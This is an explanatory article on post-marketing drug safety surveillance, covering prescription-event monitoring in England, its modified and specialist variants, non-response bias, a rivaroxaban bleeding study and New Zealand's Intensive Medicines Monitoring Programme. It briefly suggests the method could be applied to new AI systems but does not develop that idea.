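# Cohort event monitoring and prescription-event monitoring, and their use for newly released AI systems

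## What gap do these designs fill between clinical trials and voluntary reports?

Cohort event monitoring checks the safety of a new medicine after it has gone on sale. Researchers list people who have started the medicine, follow them for a set period, and record every new health event, whether or not anyone suspects the medicine caused it. Prescription-event monitoring (PEM), the English version, finds patients through their prescriptions and sends questionnaires to their doctors. New Zealand started a similar scheme, the Intensive Medicines Monitoring Programme, in the late 1970s. PEM followed in the early 1980s, and the World Health Organization (WHO) later adapted the method to malaria treatments, which patients in most affected countries get without a prescription. The systematic review *Intensive Monitoring Studies for Assessing Medicines* (2019) found 69 studies of this general type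 in 26 countries, all published between 2006 and 2016. They share an approach, enrolment-based follow-up, which means listing the users first and then asking about each one. This approach isn't specific to medicines, and in principle someone could apply it to a newly released AI system.

The medical designs exist because the two older sources of safety information, clinical trials before approval and voluntary reports afterwards, omit a good deal.

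### What trials leave unknown

In a typical clinical trial, researchers randomly assign patients to receive either a new medicine or an alternative, which may be another treatment or a placebo, and compare the results. Stricker and Psaty (2004), in *Detection, verification, and quantification of adverse drug reactions*, argued that testing before marketing provides much information about a drug's efficacy but relatively little about its safety. They called the widespread marketing of a new drug a large experiment on a population.

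Clinical trials miss some harms partly because they enroll too few people. Suppose a medicine causes liver failure in one of every 10,000 users, and 3,000 people take it in trials. The chance that the trials include at least one such case is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^3,000, or about 26%. Even then, a single case would be weak evidence that the medicine was the cause, because people who take no medicine also develop liver failure.

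The number of patients needed to detect a drug's harm grows quickly as the harm gets rarer. *Adverse Reactions and the Community* (Teeling Smith, 1982), a talk from the industry-founded Office of Health Economics in London, reports estimates by Shapiro and Sloane of the Boston Drug Epidemiology Unit for a disease that affects one person in 100,000 each year without the drug. If the drug adds one case per 500 users, detecting the increase takes about 4,000 patient-years of follow-up (a patient-year is one person followed for one year). Detecting one extra case per 10,000 users takes about 100,000 patient-years, and detecting one per 50,000 takes more than 1.5 million.

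Trials of ordinary length also cannot rule out harms that take a long time to appear. Shapiro and Sloane pointed out that some harms appear only after long use, such as the damage that chloroquine, a malaria drug, can do to the retina. They added that others, such as a cancer of the vagina, stay hidden for years or decades after exposure.

Trials can also miss effects that occur only in the kinds of patients they leave out. Kay (1983), in *Monitoring of drugs after marketing*, a review for Britain's Royal College of General Practitioners, noted that ordinary doctors give a drug to people whom trial organisers would think unsuitable: the elderly, patients with several diseases, and patients already on other drugs. Kay added that unexpected effects can be good as well as bad, and that they kept appearing after drugs were marketed, even though development before marketing rarely took less than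 ten years.

### Why voluntary reports give no rates

Once a medicine is on sale, the usual safeguard is voluntary (or spontaneous) reporting. A doctor, pharmacist or patient who suspects that it has caused harm may send a report to the regulator or manufacturer. Britain's version is the Yellow Card scheme. Western governments set up such systems in the 1960s after thalidomide, a mild sedative, damaged about 500 unborn children in Britain alone.

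Voluntary reporting covers every medicine and everyone who takes one, for as long as the medicine stays on the market, so it can pick up reactions too rare for any study of a few thousand people to detect. Stricker (2018), in *Adverse reaction signal detection methodology in pharmacoepidemiology*, judged voluntary reporting, together with case reports in medical journals, the most effective way of recognising new adverse reactions since thalidomide.

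Voluntary reports cannot supply a rate of harm. A rate requires the number of people harmed and the number exposed (or the total time for which they were exposed), and voluntary reports give neither. Suppose a regulator holds 50 reports of jaundice on a new drug. If doctors report half of all cases and a million people have taken the drug, the true rate is 100 cases in a million, or one in 10,000. If doctors report one case in twenty and 100,000 people have taken it, the same 50 reports imply 1,000 cases in 100,000, or one in 100. Sales figures can narrow the estimate of how many people were exposed, but not of how many were harmed.

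The reporting fraction also changes. ICH, a body that harmonises drug rules across Europe, Japan and the United States, lists some of the causes in its E2E guideline, *Pharmacovigilance Planning* (2004): time since launch, regulators' activity, media attention, and the disease for which doctors prescribe the drug. A newspaper scare can therefore double the reports on one drug while an equally harmful rival goes unnoticed. Prompting doctors to report more helps a little, but ICH still treats the results as voluntary reports, which nobody can use to calculate an accurate incidence.

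To tell which patients should worry, researchers need a denominator, the number of people at risk, because groups with similar relative risks can have very different absolute risks. Kay gave an example from the College's long-running study of oral contraceptives. Among women aged 35 to 44, pill users who smoked were 4.2 times as likely to die of circulatory disease as women in the comparison group, and pill users who did not smoke were 3.3 times as likely. The absolute risks were one death a year per 2,000 smokers and one per 6,700 non-smokers.

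Voluntary reporting depends on someone first suspecting that a drug caused harm, a deeper problem that better record-keeping at the regulator would not fix. Kay argued that most side effects are ordinary illnesses that become somewhat more common among users, so a doctor who sees one more heart attack or one more depressed patient notices nothing odd. Clinicians can't recognise a side effect from individual cases unless it is dramatic or very unusual. Kay also suspected that doctors are reluctant, perhaps without knowing it, to report harm from their own prescribing.

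### Recording events first and judging causes later

If doctors cannot tell which illnesses are side effects, it makes sense to have them report events rather than suspected reactions. A suspected adverse reaction is an event that someone believes the medicine may have caused. An event is anything new and noteworthy that happens to a person after starting the medicine. The World Health Organization's *A practical handbook on the pharmacovigilance of antimalarial medicines* (2007) tells health workers to record events of any severity without judging their cause. It also allows for favourable events, which may point to an unexpected benefit.

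Suppose a new blood-pressure tablet makes some people faint when they stand up, and one of them faints on the stairs, falls and breaks a leg. The surgeon who sets the bone has no reason to think about the tablet. The family doctor, who gets the hospital's letter a fortnight later, probably has none either. Nobody sends in a Yellow Card, because a broken leg doesn't look like a drug reaction and so nobody suspects one.

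In event monitoring, the doctor receives a form for recording what has happened to the patient since the first prescription. The doctor can write "broken leg" without having to connect the fracture to the drug. One such report is uninformative by itself, but suppose researchers have forms for 10,000 users and count 90 fractures in a year, when people of that age would normally have 50. The excess is a signal, meaning information that suggests a possible new harm and deserves investigation. The researchers can then check those 90 cases for faints and dizzy spells.

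To use this method, researchers need the denominator, here 10,000 users, before they start counting fractures. They also need a separate source for the 50 fractures expected in the same people without the tablet, because a list of users cannot show that number.

### From thalidomide to practolol

The idea is older than any of the programmes. David Finney, a British statistician who had worked mainly on agriculture and on measuring the strength of drugs, spent a sabbatical at Harvard in 1962. The head of its preventive medicine department suggested that he look into the thalidomide disaster and ask what statisticians could do to prevent another. Finney found no data, so he began to think about how to collect some. By 1964 he was proposing what he called drug monitoring. *A study of automated information processing systems in drug reaction surveillance* quotes his definition: "any systematic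 collection and analysis of information from the normal therapeutic use" of drugs. He described the idea more fully in *The design and logic of a monitor of drug use* (Finney, 1965). According to Jan Vandenbroucke, who interviewed him in 2009, that paper already contained the principle of PEM, which is to list all prescriptions and link them to all events.

Britain built the Yellow Card scheme for voluntary reports first, and Finney sat on the subcommittee that helped to create it. The World Health Organization notes that voluntary reporting is the easiest kind of surveillance to set up and the cheapest to run. Linking prescriptions to events for a whole country in 1964, by contrast, would have been an enormous clerical task.

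Practolol exposed a gap in voluntary reporting. This heart drug, which saved some patients' lives, reached the British market in 1970. It also caused an unusual rash, then eye damage, and in some people a thickening of the lining of the abdomen that blocked the gut. In Teeling Smith's chronology, the first reports appeared only in 1974. By the end of that year the manufacturer had 164 of them and wrote to every doctor. An official warning followed early in 1975, a restriction to hospitals that July, and the withdrawal of all oral forms in September 1976. By then patients had taken practolol for a total of about a million years, and it had injured more than 1,000 of them. The Yellow Card scheme had been running the whole time, but the danger first came to light through individual doctors who described their own cases, as had happened with thalidomide.

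Bill Inman, who had worked closely with Finney on the Yellow Card scheme, later ran the Drug Surveillance Research Unit at the University of Southampton. In 1981 he presented PEM in two articles, the first subtitled "Search for new methods". The practolol case shows why the method was attractive. Rashes, sore eyes and blocked bowels also happen to people who have never taken the drug, so a doctor who must suspect the drug before reporting them may not report them for years. PEM gives doctors a form on which they can list such events without having to suspect the drug.

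Such a form might have caught practolol sooner. A thousand injuries in a million patient-years is one per thousand users a year, which is about the smallest difference Kay thought a study could realistically detect with 10,000 users, 10,000 similar patients on another treatment, and at least a year of observation. But practolol's effects developed slowly, and a form that asks about every event can record only those that happen during monitoring. Teeling Smith thought one year of monitoring would probably have missed the effects, while three years might not have.

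He also thought that very thorough monitoring would cost too much. The estimate he used put the cost of following 100,000 patients on each of 20 new drugs for three years at £420 million a year in 1982 prices, which he calculated as about £55 million for each life saved. This calculation is rough and heavily understates the benefit of monitoring, because it counts only deaths and leaves out the people practolol injured but did not kill. The programmes did, however, settle on much smaller cohorts. The WHO handbook aims for about 10,000 patients per medicine, and the PEM studies in the 2019 review had a median of 10,479.

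### What kind of evidence this is

The international ICH guideline calls this method "drug event monitoring" and classes it as active surveillance, which seeks out outcomes instead of waiting for reports. Under its definition, the organisers may identify patients from electronic prescription data or health insurance claims, then send a questionnaire to each prescribing doctor or patient at preset intervals. The questionnaire can ask about the patient's age and sex, the reason for treatment, the dose, the dates, clinical events, and why the patient stopped.

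The guideline warns that doctors and patients may not reply and that confidentiality may be a problem. It also lists as a weakness "the unfocused nature of data collection, which can obscure important signals". That lack of focus is deliberate. Kay wanted doctors to record everything because nobody could say beforehand what would matter. Both positions have merit. With phenylbutazone, an old arthritis drug, between 25 and 40 per cent of patients had some unwanted effect, while about one in 50,000 died of a blood disorder. Someone reading open-ended forms could easily overlook those deaths among the many reports of other effects. Yet a questionnaire about blood disorders would never have turned up the broken leg. Later versions of PEM try to meet both concerns by adding specific safety questions to the general one.

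Event monitoring therefore combines features of clinical trials and voluntary reporting. Like a trial, it follows a known number of people from a known starting point, so it can produce rates. The best cohorts are inception cohorts, which follow every member from the first dose and so include early harms in patients who then stop taking the medicine. Like voluntary reporting, it covers ordinary practice. The WHO programme includes all patients who receive the medicine, whatever their age or other illnesses, and leaves their treatment to the usual local guidelines.

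These designs usually lack a trial's control group. Most of the studies in the 2019 review followed a single group of users. Kay, who wanted every user matched with a patient on another treatment, would have thought this a serious omission. ICH holds that a single cohort can measure how often an event occurs but cannot prove that the drug is associated with it. On that view, the 90 broken legs are a good reason to investigate the tablet but not yet to withdraw it.

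Event monitoring also differs from studies that reuse existing health records, because its organisers collect new information for each study from people they have already listed. Record studies can cover millions of patients quickly, but they often rely on billing data, which may lack the detail needed to answer a safety question.

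## How does prescription-event monitoring work in England?

Prescription-event monitoring starts with the dispensed prescriptions that pharmacists in England already send to a central office of the National Health Service (NHS), which uses them to calculate what it owes each pharmacy. Under a long-standing agreement, the office also gives details of prescriptions for selected new medicines to the Drug Safety Research Unit (DSRU), an independent charity in Southampton that grew out of Bill Inman's unit. The DSRU then writes to the general practitioners (GPs, or family doctors) who issued those prescriptions.

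### From the pharmacy to the green form

The study of irbesartan, a medicine for high blood pressure, shows the usual steps. The DSRU began monitoring irbesartan as soon as it went on sale in Britain in September 1997. About six months after each patient's first prescription, the DSRU posted a questionnaire, the "green form", to the GP who had prescribed the drug. In other studies it has waited up to 12 months. It sends forms in order of prescription date until it has enough patients, usually 10,000, so the cohort consists of the medicine's earliest users.

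The GP fills in a green form from the patient's notes, giving the patient's age and sex, details of the prescribing, and every significant event since treatment began. The GP does not have to decide whether the medicine caused an event. The DSRU's definition of an event begins with "any new diagnosis, any reason for referral to a consultant or admission to hospital". It also covers an unexpected change, for better or worse, in an existing illness, a clinically important change in a laboratory result, a suspected drug reaction, and any other complaint that the doctor thought important enough to write down.

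A broken leg counts as an event under this definition. A week of dizziness counts only if the patient tells a doctor about it and the doctor records it, because the GP can copy only what is in the notes.

When the forms come back, DSRU staff send GPs a further questionnaire about selected medical events and follow up deaths and pregnancies. They then calculate a rate for each kind of event. If a new concern about the medicine arises during the study, they can ask the same doctors new questions.

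*Post-marketing studies* (1998), a summary of the DSRU's work, reports 65 completed studies with an average of 10,979 patients each, and a database covering more than 700,000 people. By 2011 the DSRU had completed 109 studies, with a median cohort of 11,680. A quarter of the cohorts had fewer than about 8,700 patients, because a medicine that few doctors prescribe takes a long time to reach 10,000 users. The medicines studied included treatments for asthma, diabetes, epilepsy, depression, schizophrenia and urinary incontinence.

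### Why England could do it

Few countries could copy this procedure directly, because it relies on the way the NHS works. The NHS processes prescriptions centrally, which gives the DSRU a national list of users. Pharmacists have a financial reason to send in every prescription, so the list should be nearly complete for medicines that GPs prescribe. It also records which medicines patients collected, which is better evidence of use than a doctor's record of writing a prescription. It doesn't show whether patients took the medicine.

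NHS patients also register with a GP, whose notes on them are generally kept for life and pass to the next GP when the patient moves. Hospitals write to the GP about the patients they treat, so researchers can ask one doctor about both GP and hospital care. In a country where patients go directly to any specialist they choose, researchers would have to find and question several doctors for each patient, and might not know about all of them.

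The procedure also needs a legal basis, because the DSRU handles the names and medical details of people who have not agreed to take part. Section 251 of the National Health Service Act 2006 allows researchers to use identifiable patient information without consent in some circumstances, but they have to apply for permission. The University of Nottingham's *patients privacy notice*, written for an unrelated study, describes these circumstances as cases where seeking consent "was not practical, having regard to the cost and technology available". By October 2009 the DSRU had obtained permission from the Ethics and Confidentiality Committee of the National Information Governance Board. The researchers in the unrelated study got theirs from the Confidentiality Advisory Group of the Health Research Authority.

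The section 251 exemption affects the quality of the data as well as the cost of collecting them, because no patient has to opt in. If the DSRU had to ask each patient, those who agreed might differ in health or age from those who refused or never answered. A large gap in the data remains because doctors do not send back all the forms.

### The missing half

In 58 early PEM studies, GPs returned 58.2% of the green forms, and 52.0% of all the forms sent were usable. At that rate, the DSRU must send more than 19,000 forms to get usable information on 10,000 patients. Possible non-response bias is a bigger concern than the extra postage. This error arises when those who reply differ from those who do not.

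PEM can give biased results if the patients whose forms come back differ from those whose forms do not. GPs may be keener to complete a form for someone who reacted badly to a new medicine, because there is something to report, and this would make the medicine look more dangerous than it is. Or they may reply mainly about patients who tolerated the medicine and are still taking it, leaving out those who stopped after a week, which would make it look safer than it is.

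Suppose that 20,000 people start a new medicine and 200 of them, or 1%, develop a severe rash. GPs return usable forms for 52% of the patients without a rash. The rate that the researchers calculate then depends on how many forms GPs return for the patients with one:

| Usable forms for patients with a rash | Rashes recorded | All usable forms | Apparent rate of rash | Overall response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
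| 52% | 104 | 10,400 | 1.0% | 52.0% |
| 80% | 160 | 10,456 | 1.5% | 52.3% |
| 26% | 52 | 10,348 | 0.5% | 51.7% |

The apparent rate is three times as high in the middle row as in the bottom row, but the overall response is nearly the same. Researchers who see a 52% response therefore cannot tell which situation they are in.

Non-response can lower the apparent rate of an event, making the drug look safer, by a larger factor than it can raise it. The true rate equals the apparent rate multiplied by the overall response rate and divided by the response rate for patients who had the event. That last figure cannot exceed 100%, so with an overall response rate of 52% the apparent rate can be at most 1/0.52, or about 1.9, times the true rate. There is no similar limit on underestimates. If GPs hardly ever replied about patients with a rash, the apparent rate could be close to zero however common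 the rash was. Nobody has shown that underestimates are more common than overestimates, and the DSRU's own researchers have acknowledged that they do not know how far non-response affects their results, because the information needed to measure it is in the forms that GPs never returned.

The DSRU tried to learn why doctors didn't reply. Fewer GPs than expected had returned forms on irbesartan, and the manufacturer was running its own safety study at the same time, so competition between the two was a plausible cause. Key, Layton and Shakir (2002) reported in *Results of a postal survey of the reasons for non-response by doctors* that the unit sent out 14,502 second forms with a list of possible reasons to tick. GPs returned 3,088 of them, or 21.3%, and ticked 1,747 reasons. "I was too busy" accounted for 31.2% of the ticks, lack of payment for 13.4%, and another study for only 3.4%.

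These answers suggest that the manufacturer's study was not a major cause of non-response. They are less informative about non-response in general, because so few doctors answered the survey. Even if every tick came from a different form, doctors would have given reasons on only 12% of the forms that the unit sent out a second time. The doctors who ignored both mailings may have been even busier, or may have had objections that were not on the list. The survey also could not establish whether the missing patients had fared better or worse than the others. Key and colleagues concluded that fewer doctors would take part as long as the work remained unpaid and outside their core duties, and that researchers had to find a way to make it worthwhile for GPs.

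Even if every doctor returned the green form, the cohort would not be typical of everyone who will take the medicine. Doctors often try a new drug first on patients for whom older ones have failed, which researchers call channelling. These patients may be sicker and have more events whatever they take. Others have just switched from a similar drug, and their experience of that drug may affect how they react to the new one. The form is short and leaves little room for questions about how sick patients were or which similar drugs they had taken.

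### A longer form and a modest fee

Modified PEM (M-PEM) keeps the same prescription data, the same doctors and the general question about all events, but adds a longer questionnaire about specific safety questions. The GP may have to record the patient's other illnesses, earlier treatments and risk factors at the start, the dose and dates of treatment, and enough detail about certain events to show whether they meet a definition set in advance. The DSRU pays the GP a modest sum towards the cost of the extra work.

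The added information addresses some of the problems with the green form. If researchers know which patients had already failed on another drug, they can see how much channelling occurred and analyse those patients separately. They can adjust for differences in age or earlier illness when they compare groups. They can also check whether doctors are following the official advice on who should receive the medicine. In a study of rimonabant, a weight-loss drug, the DSRU used the design to compare the same patients' depressive episodes before and after they started treatment. This comparison would not have been possible with a form that covered only the months after the first prescription.

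M-PEM studies that paid doctors have had a median response rate of 64%, compared with roughly 50% for standard PEM. The gain is real, but this comparison slightly overstates it. In some of the studies, the DSRU first sent a short form to find out which patients were eligible, then calculated the response rate only from the clinical questionnaires that followed, so doctors who ignored the short form presumably did not count as non-responders. The studies also covered different medicines in different years, so the fee may not explain the whole improvement.

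A higher response rate also doesn't guarantee a smaller bias. At a 64% response rate, the apparent rate of an event can be at most about 1.6 times the true rate, compared with 1.9 times at 52%, but it can still be lower than the true rate by any factor. The effect on bias depends on whether the extra replies come from the doctors, and concern the patients, that the older studies were missing. If the fee mainly persuades GPs to write about straightforward patients who are still on the medicine, the bias could even grow.

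The DSRU sets the size of each M-PEM cohort according to the study's question instead of always aiming for 10,000 patients. A study of a common problem may need far fewer, which saves money and makes it possible to monitor a medicine with few users. But a smaller cohort is less likely to include a rare reaction that nobody thought to ask about, and PEM was originally designed to find such reactions.

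The DSRU accepted that trade-off. *Director of the Drug Safety Research Unit to step down next year* (2024), a press release about Saad Shakir's departure, stated that M-PEM had replaced the simple PEM studies of 25 years earlier.

### Patients who start treatment in hospital

Both kinds of PEM miss medicines prescribed in hospitals, because the central prescription data come from general practice. Many medicines for serious conditions are started in hospital, and England had no national system that recorded what each hospital prescribed to each patient. The problem also exists outside England, as only 20% of the studies in the review *Intensive Monitoring Studies for Assessing Medicines* took place in hospitals.

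Waiting until patients leave hospital and their GPs take over the prescribing would distort the results. Suppose a patient starts a new blood thinner in hospital on 1 March and gets the first GP prescription on 1 April. PEM would treat 1 April as the start. Another patient who also started on 1 March but had a fatal bleed on 10 March would never enter the cohort. The patients who did enter through a GP prescription would all have survived the first month, so the medicine would look safer than it was.

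Specialist cohort event monitoring (SCEM), which the DSRU set up in 2010, avoids this by enrolling patients where treatment begins. *Specialist Cohort Event Monitoring* (2024), an entry in the European Medicines Agency's catalogue of data sources, describes the procedure. The DSRU first recruits specialists who prescribe the medicine, with help from the NHS's clinical research network. A specialist decides on the treatment as usual and only then invites the patient to join. If the patient agrees, the specialist or a colleague fills in a baseline questionnaire from the hospital notes, then another after a set period, such as 3, 6 or 12 months. If a GP has taken over the treatment by then, the DSRU can ask the GP for the remaining information.

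SCEM requires the patient's consent in every study. The specialist sees each patient in person, so it is difficult to argue that asking is impractical. In PEM, researchers identify thousands of patients from paper records and never meet them, so asking each one would be very hard. Consent gives the DSRU access to the hospital notes and, where a study needs it, permission to contact the GP.

SCEM lets researchers reach sicker patients with more complicated treatment and follow them from the first dose. Hospital notes give exact treatment dates and more clinical detail than a GP usually has. Researchers can also enrol patients on the standard treatment alongside those on the new one. But SCEM lacks PEM's automatic national coverage. Each hospital trust (the NHS body that runs one or more hospitals) must approve the study, specialists must volunteer, and patients must consent. If a patient later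 withdraws consent, the DSRU cannot find out what happened to them.

Recruitment is slow as a result. In a study of slow-release quetiapine, an antipsychotic, the DSRU recruited from February 2010 to December 2012 and collected baseline information on 869 patients and event information on 845. That is less than a tenth the size of an ordinary PEM cohort.

### A worked case: rivaroxaban

The DSRU's study of rivaroxaban was much larger. Rivaroxaban prevents blood clots but, like other drugs of its kind, can cause dangerous bleeding. It is used, among other things, to prevent strokes in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. *Incidence of major and clinically relevant non-major bleeding in patients prescribed rivaroxaban* (Evans, Davies and colleagues, 2020) reported the results for patients who took it for that purpose and whose atrial fibrillation was not caused by certain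 heart-valve problems.

The DSRU invited every NHS trust in England and Wales, and 83 took part. Between September 2013 and January 2016 they enrolled 4,846 adults who gave written consent. The rivaroxaban group included only patients who had not taken the drug before, so the study captured their first weeks on it. Hospital staff took information from patients' medical notes at the start and after 12 weeks. A medical research fellow at the DSRU classified each reported bleed, a colleague reviewed the ambiguous ones, and an independent expert confirmed all the major ones.

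Staff returned both questionnaires for 4,625 patients, or 95.4%. After the DSRU removed four ineligible people, 2,542 of the remaining patients were on rivaroxaban and 2,067 on warfarin, the older standard treatment. Most of those on rivaroxaban were taking it to treat or prevent clots in the legs or lungs. The atrial fibrillation group had a median age of 76 and contained 965 people; the researchers had calculated that they needed at least 561.

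Ten of the 965 patients (1.0%) had a major bleed within the 12 weeks. Only two had a major bleed in the digestive tract, two in the urinary or genital tract, and two inside the skull, the sites that most concerned the researchers. Another 41 patients (4.3%) had less serious bleeds that still needed medical attention. The rate of major bleeds was 5.5 per 100 patient-years, compared with 3.6 in the main clinical trial.

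The higher rate is weak evidence that ordinary patients bleed more than trial patients. There were only ten major bleeds, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 2.6 to 10.1 per 100 patient-years, and includes the trial's figure. The trial also followed patients for longer, a median of 707 days. If bleeds cluster in the early weeks of treatment, a rate taken from those weeks alone will be higher than one measured over a longer period. Evans and colleagues advised caution about the comparison.

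The study included more than 2,000 patients on warfarin, the standard treatment, but it could not show whether rivaroxaban was safer. The researchers had included the warfarin group to learn why doctors chose one drug over the other and how the patients differed at the start. They ruled out a direct comparison of bleeding because they had used different entry rules about earlier treatment for the two groups.

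The 95.4% for SCEM is not directly comparable with the 52% in early PEM studies, because the two figures have different denominators. The PEM figure is a share of all the patients for whom the DSRU sent a form. The SCEM figure is a share of those who had already agreed to take part, so it leaves out patients who declined, patients whom no specialist invited, and everyone at trusts that did not take part. Much of the selection that happens after enrolment in PEM happens before enrolment in SCEM, so the SCEM response rate does not reflect it.

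The researchers could check part of this selection by comparing the trusts that took part with the others. The two groups were similar in geography and type, but participating trusts had higher sales of rivaroxaban and were slightly more likely to have local guidelines for its use. Their doctors may therefore have had more experience with the drug. If experience makes bleeding less likely, the study would understate the risk elsewhere.

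The number of patients also limits what a study like this can find. It could measure bleeding because researchers already knew that rivaroxaban causes bleeding and had defined it in advance. An unknown reaction that affected one patient in 1,000 would have produced about one case among the 965, with a 38% chance of none. In a PEM cohort of 10,000, it would produce about ten cases, although some could still be missed because of non-response.

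### Who runs and pays for these studies now

The DSRU still offers event monitoring, once its main business, as one method among several. EMA's *Drug Safety Research Unit (DSRU)* (2021), a catalogue entry that the agency updated in January 2026, describes a not-for-profit organisation that carries out safety studies in general practice and in hospitals. The entry also lists registries, reviews of published evidence and studies of an existing database of GP records. PharmaTimes' *Linda Härmark* (2025) reported that Härmark, who came from Lareb, the Dutch centre for drug safety, would succeed Shakir as director after his 26 years in charge.

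It is unclear how many patients the DSRU is following this way. The agency updated its SCEM entry in November 2025, but neither entry names a study in progress, and the newest SCEM results in the list of publications date from 2020. The entries are good evidence that the DSRU could run such a study in 2026, but they do not show that it was running one.

Drug companies provide most of the money. EMA lists SCEM's main financial support as industry funding or contract research, and the DSRU has declared an interest in further research that companies pay for. In 2015 the unit stated that it received unconditional donations from manufacturers, and that these companies had no control over how it conducted or published its studies. European regulators also reviewed the protocols of SCEM studies at that time. These safeguards limit a company's influence over the results, but they have less effect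 on which medicines are studied. The DSRU carried out its first three SCEM studies, including the one on rivaroxaban, to meet safety commitments that manufacturers had made as part of a medicine's approval. A new medicine is therefore more likely to get such a cohort if a regulator insists on one and a manufacturer pays for it.

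## What did New Zealand's Intensive Medicines Monitoring Programme do differently?

New Zealand's Intensive Medicines Monitoring Programme (IMMP) began in 1977 and was publicly funded, whereas the DSRU is funded mainly by drug companies. Its staff worked at the University of Otago in Dunedin, which had housed a national centre for reports of adverse reactions since 1965. According to a history by Medsafe (2019), the country's medicines regulator and a unit of the Ministry of Health, the health department paid for the centre's registry of reactions.

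### Prescriptions, questionnaires and other records

Pharmacies sent details of prescriptions for monitored medicines directly to the programme, rather than through a central office as in England. Staff built each cohort from these details and later sent questionnaires to the doctors who had prescribed the medicine. They also added reports from the national voluntary scheme and linked patients in the cohort to other databases, such as records of deaths and hospital admissions.

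The extra sources partly make up for missing questionnaires. If an English GP never returns a green form, the DSRU may learn nothing about that patient. New Zealand's programme could still find out about a death or a hospital stay if the doctor didn't reply, but probably not about a fainting fit at home.

Medsafe's *Minutes of the 118th Medicines Adverse Reactions Committee Meeting* (2004) give an example of the mix of sources. The committee, a group of doctors who advise the health minister, reviewed seven deaths that the programme had recorded among patients on clozapine or risperidone, two antipsychotics. Five reports came from drug companies, two of them jointly with a hospital pharmacist or doctor, and two came from GPs. The committee asked the Otago centre for more information on three of the deaths, including an autopsy report and a coroner's report.

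The programme chose medicines that belonged to a new class, whose effects were not yet well known, or that resembled medicines that had already raised safety concerns, according to Medsafe's *Prescriber Update* (2009), a bulletin for doctors. Medsafe's *Minutes of the 120th Medicines Adverse Reactions Committee Meeting* (2004) list nine products being monitored in late 2004: four antipsychotics, three COX-2 inhibitors (a class of anti-inflammatory painkillers), the weight-loss drug sibutramine, and an intrauterine contraceptive that releases a hormone. Monitoring related medicines in the same way makes them easier to compare, although doctors may give each one to a different kind of patient.

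The programme studied devices as well as drugs. A 2003 article in Medsafe's *Prescriber Update* covered the programme's studies of inserting another intrauterine device, Multiload.

### What doctors reported and what patients learned

Medsafe asked doctors to report all clinical events in patients taking a monitored medicine. Its list included deaths, accidents, changes in an existing illness, abnormal changes in test results, possible interactions between medicines, and any new event, "even if minor or common". The DSRU relies more on doctors to judge which events are important, so New Zealand's programme could collect more reports of minor events.

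Doctors could also report an event when it happened, without waiting for a questionnaire, on the form they used for ordinary adverse reactions. Medsafe printed the list of monitored medicines in *Prescriber Update* so that doctors would know which ones to report on.

Medsafe also reminded doctors to tell patients that their medicine was being monitored, that the programme received details of their prescriptions, and that it might ask the doctor how they had fared. Doctors were to give patients an explanatory leaflet if possible. This approach falls between PEM and SCEM. Patients were told about the monitoring, but the bulletin had no instruction to ask for their consent, so refusals need not have distorted the cohort. Telling patients may still have affected the data, since people who know their medicine is being monitored may mention more complaints to their doctor.

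### The trade-off of a small population

New Zealand had about four million people, less than a tenth of England's population. Staff found it fairly easy to keep in touch with doctors and pharmacists, who responded at high rates. But a cohort could take several years to grow large, and by then a medicine with a serious unknown harm could have reached far more people in bigger countries.

The delay depended on how popular the medicine was. Monitoring of sibutramine began in April 2001, and three years later the cohort had 13,750 patients. At a steady pace, it would have reached PEM's usual target of 10,000 in a little over two years. The cohort for celecoxib, one of the COX-2 inhibitors, grew to 32,630 in less than three years, so it probably passed 10,000 within the first year.

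Slow enrolment let staff follow prescriptions over a long period, so they could see when doctors changed their prescribing and ask why patients had stopped treatment. They could also spot use that the official product information advised against, without needing a report of harm. For rofecoxib, another COX-2 inhibitor, about 3,000 prescriptions, or 9% of the total, were for 50 mg a day. Of these, 63% were for more than five days, although the product information did not recommend long-term use at that dose.

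Finding out what had happened to the patients took much longer than listing them. The figures below come from the minutes of the December 2003 and June 2004 meetings, which Medsafe published.

| Medicine | Date of count | Patients in cohort | Patients followed up | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celecoxib | November 2003 | 32,630 | 6,200 | 19% |
| Rofecoxib | November 2003 | 26,666 | 4,536 | 17% |
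| Sibutramine | April 2004 | 13,750 | 1,029 | 7% |

These shares can't be compared with the 52% response rate in early PEM studies because they are not response rates. For celecoxib and rofecoxib, staff had sent out only about half of the questionnaires.

Even so, the backlog limited what the programme could find at that stage. Staff had followed up 1,029 sibutramine patients, about as many as the 965 in the rivaroxaban study. A group that size may not include even one case of a reaction that affects one patient in 1,000. The programme might still learn of cases among the other 12,700 or so patients through voluntary reports.

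Combining several sources also makes rates harder to calculate. By April 2004 the programme had 142 reports of adverse events with sibutramine from copies of prescriptions, voluntary reports, the manufacturer and the questionnaires. Dividing 142 by the whole cohort gives about 1%, which is too low if many patients had events that nobody had yet asked about. Dividing by the 1,029 patients followed up gives about 14%, which is too high if many of the reports concerned other patients. The events and patients in a rate should come from the same source, for example by dividing the events on returned questionnaires by the number of patients those questionnaires covered.

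### The 2004 funding dispute

An issue of *Prescriber Update* published in May 2004 did not mention the programme. The advisory committee discussed the omission on 22 June. Medsafe explained that when the bulletin went to print, it was unclear which medicines would stay under monitoring, partly because Medsafe and the programme's own panel had been reviewing them. Committee members thought Medsafe had acted too soon. They noted that it had also dropped a sentence asking doctors to report all suspected reactions to new medicines, a request that also mattered for voluntary reporting.

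New Zealand was then planning a joint medicines agency with Australia. At the same meeting, committee members said the country should keep the strengths of its own system, including its use of both passive and active surveillance.

In July, Herxheimer (2004) published *Letter on the New Zealand Ministry of Health Decision to Stop Funding* in the *British Medical Journal*, addressed to the health minister, Annette King, on behalf of 35 doctors from 16 countries. Sumner Burstyn reproduced much of it in *IMMP / The Independent Safety Monitoring Board*, an October 2004 opinion column attacking a new vaccine. The doctors wrote that regulators elsewhere "admired and envied" the programme, and they credited it with early regulatory action on two antidepressants, mianserin and nefazodone. They called voluntary reporting essential but said that gross under-reporting and other biases made it unsafe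 to rely on alone.

The ministry replied on King's behalf and said the programme's systems were out of date. The programme's former director, David Coulter, answered that the minister "should feel embarrassed" by the reply. The column is hostile to the ministry and does not quote its reply, so it is a poor guide to how strong the ministry's case was.

The ministry's criticism had some merit. The programme relied on copies of prescriptions and on questionnaires that doctors had to fill in, and by early 2004 it had a large backlog. But these problems were as much a reason to modernise the programme as to end it. In June the Otago centre had told the committee about new software, developed for intensive monitoring of vaccines, that allowed reporting in real time, and suggested that the same approach might work for the IMMP. The foreign doctors defended the programme mainly by pointing to what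 it had already found, which did not address the complaint about its methods.

The programme was still monitoring medicines in November 2004, when Medsafe published the list of nine products again. It had closed four of the cohorts to new patients but continued to follow them up.

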